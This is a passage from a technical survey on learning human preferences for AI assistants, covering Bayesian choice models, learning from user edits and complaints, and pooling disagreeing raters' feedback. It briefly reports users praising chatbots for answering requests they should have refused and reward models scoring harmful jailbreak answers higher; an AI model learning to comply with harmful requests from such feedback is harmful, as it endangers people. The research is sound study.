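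The system then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the person's preferences. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of preferences by the probability that someone with those preferences would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant sees a colleague pick restaurant A over restaurant B. It knows the two kinds of taste in the group but thinks this person is equally likely to have either. People in the A camp value the restaurants at 10 and 4, and people in the B camp value them at 0 and 8. If β is 0.5, someone in the A camp picks A with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(2)), or 0.95, and someone in the B camp picks A with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(4)), or 0.02. The posterior probability that the colleague belongs to the A camp is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 0.98. The table repeats the calculation with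 a β of 0.1.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone in the A camp picks A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Chance that someone in the B camp picks A | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Probability that this colleague is in the A camp | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The colleague did the same thing in both columns, so only the assumed β explains the difference. With a β of 0.1, the assistant would need to see six such choices to become as confident as it is after one choice with a β of 0.5. Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If people's true β is 0.1, a member of the B camp picks A almost a third of the time, and an assistant that assumes 0.5 will then assign 98 percent probability to the wrong camp.

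Watching more choices doesn't fully solve this problem, because the formula contains only the product of β and value. A careless person with strong preferences behaves exactly like a careful person with mild ones. The example avoids it by taking the values in the table as given, which a real assistant can't do.

### When the assumptions about behaviour are wrong

The system can also be wrong about which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that this is a risk whenever the person chooses from a set that nobody wrote down. If B and C were both full that day, anyone would have picked A, so the probability that the colleague is in the A camp should stay at 0.5. An assistant without the booking information will still raise it to 0.98. If only B was full, the colleague chose between A and C, and the probability should rise to 0.93.

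The formula also assumes that people already know what each option is like. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated what happens when they don't. A simulated person moved around a five-by-five grid, and an observer tried to work out which of 25 reward functions the person had, starting with a probability of 4 percent for each. When the person was still learning how the grid worked but the observer assumed they already knew, the observer's probability for the true reward function was barely above 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. The observer did about as badly when it treated an experienced person as a learner. But when the observer correctly assumed that the person was learning, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent over a wide range of wrong settings for how they learned.

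A learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions that each produce an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their actions don't show which fruit they prefer. A learner reveals their preference by repeating an action that happened to produce the fruit they wanted and abandoning one that didn't. Similarly, a new colleague who tries A, B and C in turn reveals little about their taste until they go back to B the following week, which is strong evidence that they prefer it.

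### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use each edit that a person makes to a draft to write a short description of that person's taste. Their system, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged and works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, the system looks up the most similar past requests and the descriptions it stored with them.
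2. The language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and follows it when writing the draft.
3. The person edits the draft. If they change very little, the system stores the same description with the new request.
4. If they change more, the language model writes a description that would explain the edit, and the system stores that instead.

The test of CIPHER used 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's taste depended on the type of document, which CIPHER had to infer. For example, the user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER for each task reduced total editing by about 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, though the best version differed between the two. A system that knew the user's true taste reduced editing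 by 86 percent for summaries and 94 percent for emails.

Two simpler systems learned a single description for all documents. Their summaries needed 20 and 35 percent more editing than those from the system that learned nothing, probably because they followed a mistaken description more closely than an untrained model would follow any description. An assistant that merges several people's edits into one description could fail the same way.

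The evidence from real people is thin. Seven evaluators whom the researchers knew personally compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to its best competitor's in 11 of them. Three other people edited CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned them rather than their own.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use edits to train the model itself. They point out that a single edit supports three kinds of training. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, learn that it is better than the original, or learn to reduce the amount of editing. For the second kind, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model. DPO applies the noisy-choice formula and measures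 a text's value by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began.

How well a training method works depends on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues simulated thorough users, who fixed everything they disliked, and casual users, who fixed a random part of it. They then tested every trained model on thorough users. An untrained model's summaries needed about 0.95 edits per word. Imitating thorough users' edits reduced this to 0.54, but imitating casual users' edits left it at 0.93, because the model also copied the faults those users had left in. DPO did better than imitation with casual edits, at 0.83, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training, at 1.08. Training on both objectives together reduced the rate to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with casual ones.

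On emails, however, DPO alone did slightly better than the combined method when edits were thorough and much better when they were casual. Misra and colleagues therefore tried training several models and choosing among them during use, based on the amount of editing. This method was not the best in any of the four settings, but in its worst setting it came about as close to the best method as the combined method did in its own worst setting. They did not test the approach that treats editing as a cost, and the study had no human participants.

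### Turning complaints into training examples

When a chatbot user criticizes an answer instead of editing it, the conversation often contains no better version to compare it with. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger model to supply one. It starts with 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access.

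1. GPT-4 checks each message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error.
2. From these messages, GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers.
3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4 writes the preferred answer to the same prompt, following the summary and an added instruction to be safe.

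About 13 percent of the conversations contained feedback, and the procedure produced 20,281 pairs of answers. In a second version, the small model being trained wrote both answers itself, one with the summary and one without. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs in which the supposedly better answer didn't match the summary.

GPT-4's labels in the first step are imperfect. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between humans. But most of the training pairs depend on dissatisfaction, which is harder to recognise.

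Shi and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs, first by imitating the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, with answers that GPT-4 wrote and judged without feedback from users. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a reference model's and corrects for length. Phi 3 won 24.3 percent of comparisons before training, 32.5 percent after training on UltraFeedback and 34.9 percent after training on WildFeedback. Most of the improvement therefore came from GPT-4, and about two points from using real conversations and complaints. For Qwen 2, UltraFeedback was slightly better, at 40.6 against 39.4 percent. When Qwen 2 wrote its own answers, WildFeedback had a clearer advantage, at 42.6 against 38.3 percent.

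The researchers also built a test from 540 held-out requests. LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5 percent of comparisons and lost in 38.8 percent. When the judge also saw a summary of what the user had asked for, its win rate rose to 50.8 percent. But the researchers wanted the test to measure what most people want, so they grouped similar requests and kept those whose preferences were closest to the rest of their group. This rule would probably keep the A camp's requests and drop the B camp's.

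### Rewritten answers and personal histories

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's approach to the same kind of data, called reinforcement learning from human interaction. They sorted user messages from multi-turn WildChat conversations into five types. About 27 percent opened a conversation, 40 percent made a new request, 27 percent retried a request with feedback, 5 percent repeated a request without adding anything, and just over 1 percent expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of messages were retries with feedback.

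Jin and colleagues use a language model to summarise each user's past conversations as a persona, a short description of what that person tends to like. They use the persona in two ways. In user-guided rewrites, the model revises a disappointing answer using the user's next message, and is trained to prefer the revision to the original. In user-based rewards, which also work for requests that never received feedback, the model writes 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model scores them using the persona, and the best and worst answers form a preference pair. Both methods include the persona in the prompt during training, so the model learns what this person wants instead of what everyone wants.

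To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the small model they were training. The users' complaints were therefore written about different answers. A strict filter also removed low-quality examples and any rewrite that scored below the original.

The main test used the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. An AI judge read each user's earlier conversations and decided whether the user would prefer Llama's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The judge chose Llama's answer 32.5 percent of the time before training, 52.0 percent after training with user-guided rewrites, and 51.3 percent with user-based rewards. Training with rewrites that ignored the user's feedback and started again from the request still raised the rate to 46.3 percent, so about 14 of the 20 points gained with user-guided rewrites didn't depend on that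 feedback.

Ten people also compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 73 and 74 percent of the time. The requests came from WildChat users, so the ten people had to guess what those users would have liked.

Simpler feedback can help with reasoning too. Jin and colleagues had simulated users respond to 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems by saying which step looked wrong, without giving the correct answer. Training on the model's revised solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. But the simulated users based their comments on human annotations of each step, whereas real users may misjudge which step is wrong.

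### Comparing a model with itself after the reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of self-distillation that does not require rewriting answers. A language model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply, and the method relies on this ability.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they had asked for one word. The method goes back to the original answer and calculates the probability of each token, or piece of a word, twice. The first calculation uses only the conversation up to the answer. The second adds the user's later complaint to the prompt and tells the model to use it as a guide. Each token then gets the score

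log(probability with the user's reply) − log(probability without it).

Suppose the probability of a comma after "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the complaint is added to the model's context. The comma's score is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes it less likely. Tokens that the complaint makes more likely get positive scores, and training reinforces them. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the two probabilities are nearly the same, so the model hardly changes.

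Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how people reply and how the model interprets their replies, the total score of an answer equals its value to the user minus a normalising term. These assumptions play the same role as β and the set of options in the lunch example, but nobody writes them down, because the method relies on the language model's interpretation of the message. If the model mistakes a curious question for a complaint, it will learn the wrong thing about what the user wants.

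The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and the model improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, coding, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but got slightly worse on hard maths and coding questions. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the same conversations, its win rate halved to 18.9 percent, so the gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT.

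The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference. However, the same language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, and real people are unlikely to express their preferences as consistently.

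### Evidence that conversational feedback is noisy

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives reasons for caution. The study used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, whose users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. Even finding the feedback was difficult. In hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

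Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Rewarding every answer that users praised could therefore train a model to answer such requests.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps in training a model. They took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each disappointing answer, one from the request alone and one that also took the complaint into account. They then trained two small models to imitate one version or the other. The table compares the results on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions written for testing, while WildBench uses longer and more complicated requests from real users.

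| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without | MT-Bench, with | WildBench, without | WildBench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and made no real difference in the other. On WildBench it hurt every time, and Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had before training. Also on WildBench, training on new answers to randomly chosen requests worked slightly better than training on new answers to requests that had led to complaints.

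### Why the results disagree

Jin and colleagues made almost the same comparison as Liu and colleagues, also with WildChat conversations, and found that using the complaint helped. One difference between the studies is filtering. Jin and colleagues' user-guided rewrites improved results on the main test by 23.4 points with their filter, but by only 2.5 points without it. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 rewrites in each condition without a comparable filter, so their models may have learned from many complaints that were mistaken, harmful or misclassified.

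Self-distillation depends less on filtering, perhaps because irrelevant replies produce scores close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on WildFeedback and 1.4 when trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations. But on hard maths and coding questions, it gained 1.5 points with WildFeedback and lost 0.6 with the random conversations.

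Filtering can discard evidence of what particular people want. Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise. Some of it surely is, but someone with unusual tastes would also give such feedback. Using the persona to score rewrites gives some protection against this loss if the persona is accurate.

The studies also trained their models differently. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate an improved answer to the original request, without showing them the complaint that explained the improvement. For example, a user might ask for a good restaurant, get a suggestion and then say they only have half an hour. The improved answer names somewhere nearby, but the original request doesn't mention time. A model that imitates many such answers learns to guess unstated wishes, which could help with vague requests and hurt with detailed ones. Liu and colleagues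 suggest a similar explanation for their WildBench results.

Jin and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse answers and included the persona in the prompt, which can explain some of these differences. Imitating only the better answers worked less well. This fits the experiments on edits, where imitation failed when users had fixed only some of what they disliked.

The choice of test matters at least as much. On the test that used each user's history, rewrites based on feedback beat rewrites from scratch by 5.7 points. The difference was only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is not tailored to any particular user, and 1.2 on the similar Arena-Hard. Jin and colleagues' results on general tests are therefore much closer to Liu and colleagues' than their headline figures suggest. What a user says in conversation seems mainly useful for learning about that user, and a test of general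 ability is a poor way to detect this.

None of the studies of chat logs asked the people who had complained whether the new answers were better. AI models did most of the judging, and in *WildFeedback* GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 57 percent of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 63 percent. The complaints were also about older models, such as early versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna, and Jin and colleagues expect people's behaviour to change as models improve. An assistant in daily use has an advantage because the same people return, so it can check whether the colleague who asked for somewhere quieter has to ask again.

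## Separating several people's preferences in shared data

So far the assistant has had a record of which colleague it is observing, but systems often lack one. Companies usually train on pooled data, meaning feedback from several people merged without a record of who gave it. Five colleagues who share one account also produce pooled data. A model trained on this data normally gives each option a single score, and most of the group may prefer another option to the one with the highest score.

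### One score for five people

Suppose the assistant collects 100 choices for each pair of restaurants, spread evenly over the five colleagues, and everyone always picks what they prefer. The three people in the A camp rank the restaurants A, B, C, and the two in the B camp rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to B and A to C, by 60 choices to 40 in each case, and everyone prefers B to C.

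The assistant then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each restaurant one score and predicts choices with the first section's formula for comparing video clips. The derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so each restaurant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair occurs equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the restaurant with the most wins gets the highest score. A has 60 + 60 = 120 wins, B has 40 + 100 = 140 and C has 40, so the model ranks B first.

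Solving the equations with C's score fixed at 0 gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The table compares the resulting predictions with the data.

| | Actual choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions add up to the right number of wins for each restaurant but are wrong for every pair. The model even predicts that most people prefer B to A. More data would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. The model ranks B first because everyone prefers it to C.

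### The Borda result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens in general. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data, such as who gave the feedback, what day it was or which instructions they were following. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that usually gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 and C gets 2.

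The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data and an equal chance that any pair is compared. It also assumes the model can give each option any score, with a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best solution exists. The result covers only the order of the options. Real reward models are neural networks trained on limited and uneven data, so they may depart from the Borda order.

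The ranking can change if some pairs are compared more often than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, the training method from the previous section, ranks options by a Borda count weighted by how often each option appears in the comparisons. In the lunch example, A would come first if the assistant compared A with B more than twice as often as it compared either of them with C, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

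Shirali and colleagues also analysed a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated how much each of three political groups valued each answer. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was no group's favourite. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the top-ranked answer.

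The next section discusses whether a compromise such as B is a good choice for the group. Either way, a designer who pools the data gets this rule without choosing it, and gets a different rule if the comparisons are uneven.

### Why comparisons don't reveal average values

Many designers want the score to represent an option's average value to the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. This condition could hold for careless raters who share the same tastes, but it does not hold for the lunch group, whose members disagree far more about A than about B. The group's average values are 6 for A, 5.6 for B and 2 for C. Ranking by these averages matches the majority's preference on every pair, but the pooled model still puts B first.

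No other algorithm can reliably recover the averages from the same data. If the A camp valued restaurant A at 5 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A's average would fall to 3, well below B's. The assistant would have identical data in both cases, so it could not tell which restaurant had the higher average.

Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy choices don't solve this, even though people with strong preferences choose more consistently. In one argument, they start with any group, multiply everyone's values by a large number such as 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average value of each option stays the same, but 99 percent of the choices are now coin tosses. With a large enough multiplier, the data from any group look like coin tosses, whatever the group's averages are.

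Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how pooling people's feedback could do harm. A chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on the pooled feedback learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little reading but could deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college. Standard pooling can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same problem and proposes an alternative method.

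### What pooling does to each person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate who gains and who loses when a model trains on pooled choices. They compare the model with a lottery that, for each request, picks a rater at random and does what that person would choose. On average over all requests, each person benefits as much from the model as from the lottery. The result assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, that the mix of requests is the same in training and in use, and that the model chooses at random with the probabilities it predicts.

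In the lunch example, suppose the assistant chooses within each pair of restaurants equally often, and we measure each person's gain relative to a coin toss. The lottery picks A over B 60 percent of the time, 10 points more than a coin would, which is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to someone in the A camp. They also gain 1 from the choice between A and C and 2 from the choice between B and C, for an average of 1.2 per choice. Someone in the B camp gains an average of only 0.07. The fitted model chooses differently within every pair, as the earlier table shows, but gives each camp the same average gain as the lottery does. An assistant that always picked the highest-scoring restaurant would follow the Borda order instead, and the result would not apply.

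Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied real choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers. They estimated each person's values from that person's choices. Some people did worse under pooled training than if the model had picked between the answers at random. But this also happened under a model that maximised average benefit, so pooling isn't the only cause. Limiting how much anyone could lose protected these people but lowered the average benefit, and stricter limits lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for this reduction.

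These estimates describe each answer by only 15 features, so they could miss harms that depend on anything else. They also require knowing who made each choice, so nobody could have identified the people who were left worse off if the data had been pooled.

### What a 60:40 split can mean

Disagreement in the data doesn't always mean that people have different tastes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from one person's inconsistency and from indifference that a forced choice hides. The table shows three large populations that would each choose A over B 60 percent of the time.

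| Population | Two random people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People who would answer "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fifths always prefer A, two fifths always prefer B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 60 percent of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| One fifth always prefer A, and the rest toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

If the assistant only has anonymous forced choices, it can't tell whether people's tastes differ, everyone is inconsistent, or most people don't care. If tastes differ, the assistant should learn them separately. If everyone is inconsistent, it can average out the noise. If most people don't care, it would learn more by asking about something else.

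Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking people the same question twice reveals the lasting differences between them. They measure each person's leaning from −1 (always chooses B) to 1 (always chooses A). The variance of these leanings is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. A "no preference" option reveals indifference. An assistant needs both repeated answers and "no preference" responses to separate all three sources of disagreement.

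The amount of data needed is less clear. For a single question, if the true values are at least 0.1 from the thresholds that decide the response, a 95 percent guarantee requires, in the worst case, about 61,000 anonymous choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 choices with a "no preference" option. In simulations, 512 anonymous choices per question and at most 64 of each of the other kinds were enough to pick the right response reliably. The researchers did not test the method on real people.

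The method also assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by their stable taste, and that the first doesn't influence the second. A colleague who answers the same question twice in one morning will probably remember and repeat the first answer, which makes an inconsistent person look consistent. Waiting a few weeks before asking again reduces this problem but gives tastes time to change. A group that has lunch together every week gives such repeated answers without anyone having to ask.

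Repeated choices still don't reveal average values. Suppose everyone in one population picks A over B 55 percent of the time. In another, 90 percent of people pick A 61 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent pick it 1 percent of the time. Both populations choose A 55 percent of the time overall. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the first values A more on average, while the second values B more because the few who avoid A prefer B so strongly. Data with two choices per person would distinguish these populations. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats, other pairs of populations produce identical data and have opposite average rankings.

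### Ties and three-way choices

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, so a system doesn't have to discard them or force a choice. Recording ties preserves evidence of indifference that forced choices hide, but it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from stable groups with different preferences.

Choices among three options reveal more about the camps than pairwise comparisons do. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) compares two populations. In the first, all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50:50 in both populations. But when people pick their favourite of the three, each option gets a third of the votes in the first population, while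 in the second A and C get half each and B gets none.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that some common measures of disagreement, such as how much an option's rank varies between people, require data on choices among three options. For any size of choice set, some populations can be told apart only with larger sets. But the method needs only the share of people who pick each option, so the system doesn't have to store individual answers. This protects privacy well in a large survey, but in a group of five, 20 percent is one person, and the others may easily guess who.

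*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) similarly finds that pairwise choices are not enough to learn people's underlying preferences if each person makes only a limited number, even with an unlimited number of people. Rankings of three or more answers are enough, even if they are incomplete. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise choices also can't reveal correlations in what people like, such as whether those who love A tend to dislike C, and argues for asking people to choose the best of three.

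Pairwise data are sometimes enough under strong assumptions. If the assistant knew that the five colleagues never chose at random, it could work out their rankings from the three percentages. Everyone prefers B to C, so the only possible rankings are A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. A beats B 60 percent of the time, so 60 percent of the colleagues must have the ranking A-B-C. A also beats C 60 percent of the time, so nobody has B-A-C and the other 40 percent have B-C-A. This reasoning would fail if people sometimes chose at random.

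### Several acceptable answers

Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions on which local views might differ. For each of 107 questions, three people saw three answers and marked each as acceptable or not. For 85 questions (79 percent), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. For example, people could accept either 1957, when Malaya left British rule, or 1963, when the wider federation formed, as the year Malaysia became independent.

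Picking one winner per question made the answers in position C look unpopular. They won 14 questions, while the answers in position A won 57. But a majority accepted the C answers on 73 questions, almost as many as the 79 for A. Part of A's lead in wins may come from how the researchers broke ties, since B received more acceptances than A overall.

The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted each answer independently at random with that probability, about 80 percent of questions would still have had two or more answers acceptable to a majority. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer, which forced comparisons can't record. But the 79 percent figure doesn't show that the same groups accept the same answers for shared reasons. The written explanations are better evidence of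 that.

The lunch assistant could use the same kind of question. If it asked which restaurants people would be happy with, the answers might show that all five would accept B, the favourite of two people, and three would accept A.

### Recording who gave the feedback

The simplest remedy is to attach a user identifier to each piece of feedback and fit a separate model to each person. This works well for five colleagues who use the assistant for months. With millions of users, most people provide too little data for a model of their own, and a record of everything each person chose is a privacy risk even if it contains no names.

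A less intrusive approach is to record only that two judgements came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then adjust DPO's formula to allow for that variation. The adjustment is an approximation that brings DPO closer to the policy with the highest average value.

Shirali and colleagues consider much richer data, in which people fall into a few types and one person of each type judges every pair of answers. They look for a consistent loss function, a training objective that leads to the best policy for the average user as the data grow. One such function uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of everyone choosing X as opposed to everyone choosing Y are exp(total value of X − total value of Y), so unanimous choices are enough to recover the difference in average value.

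This approach wastes a lot of data. If five types each chose at random, only one case in 16 would be unanimous, and with ten types only one in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss function for methods like DPO that train the policy directly must ignore every case in which the types disagree. If the assistant treated each colleague as a separate type, it would discard practically every comparison between A and B, the choice that divides the group.

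Designers can avoid this conflict between consistency and efficient use of data by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results. This uses all the judgements, but it requires training and storing several models, and their values must be comparable between types.

### Grouping people into types

Designers don't need to know the types in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues adapt DPO to discover them using expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden groups. It starts with a rough model for each type and repeats two steps:

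1. For each person, it estimates the probability that they belong to each type, given everything they have chosen.
2. It retrains the model for each type, giving each person's choices a weight equal to that probability.

In the lunch example, a colleague who keeps choosing C over A would soon count almost entirely towards the B camp's model. That model is also trained on the other member's choices, so each person needs to provide less data than a model of their own would require. The system still needs a label showing which choices came from the same person, but this can be an arbitrary number instead of a name. Chidambaram and colleagues then combine the models into one policy, using a balancing rule that limits how badly the policy can serve any type of person.

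Grouping people this way assumes that members of a type want roughly the same things. If a hard-of-hearing colleague avoids A only because of the noise, the method may group them with people who prefer B, because their choices look similar. It would then recommend B even on a day when A was quiet. Using more types would reduce such errors but leave less data for each model.

### Learning a range of values without identifiers

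Some methods model disagreement without recording who disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. They didn't give the model the instruction used for each comparison.

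The researchers measured how much of the variation in value depended on the answers themselves rather than on hidden context, with 1 meaning all of it. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop showed that relevant context was missing from the combined data.

They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts, and another version of the new method did so for 32 percent. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the lowest 1 percent of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject, the new method's rate fell to 13 percent. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness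 was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. These figures describe only the reward models, because the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

A wide range of values shows only that hidden context matters. For restaurant A, people could be split into two camps, or everyone's mood could change from week to week.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a method that learns several complete reward functions from pooled comparisons. For any two answers, the weighted share of functions that rank one higher must match the share of people who prefer it. For the lunch group, two functions would match all three percentages if one had 60 percent of the weight and ranked the restaurants A, B, C, and the other had 40 percent and ranked them B, C, A. Shapira and colleagues report that small sets of functions can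 come close to matching real data and that the functions differ in meaningful ways.

The set of functions may still describe the wrong population. In Ouaguenouni and colleagues' example, a mixture of all six rankings and a pair of opposite rankings both match the pairwise data perfectly. The method also doesn't assign functions to people. It can help a chatbot offer answers that reflect a range of views, but the lunch assistant couldn't use it to identify which colleague to ask before booking A.

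### Written summaries of each user

A reward model can serve many people if it receives a description of the person along with the answer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, turned each person's past choices into a list of numbers for the reward model to use. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the numbers with a short text. Their method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), trains two models in turn:

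1. A language model reads a person's past conversations and writes a summary of what they like.
2. A reward model reads the summary and two new answers, and predicts which answer the person will prefer. It trains on the person's actual choices.
3. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, so it learns to include whatever helps the prediction.

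The training matters because an ordinary summary can miss what a user prefers. For a simulated user who liked answers about cats, an untrained summariser wrote that the user preferred short, factual information, while the trained one identified the interest in cats.

The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer. The first four tests used simulated users. The last used PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various chatbots.

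| Test | Pooled model | List of numbers | Full history in the prompt | PLUS | Told the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like cats or dogs | 44.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| New users who like birds or rabbits | 49.5% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Users who want helpfulness or honesty | 58.1% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Users who want some of four qualities | 53.5% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
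| Real users, on new conversations | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.1% | 62.9% | – |

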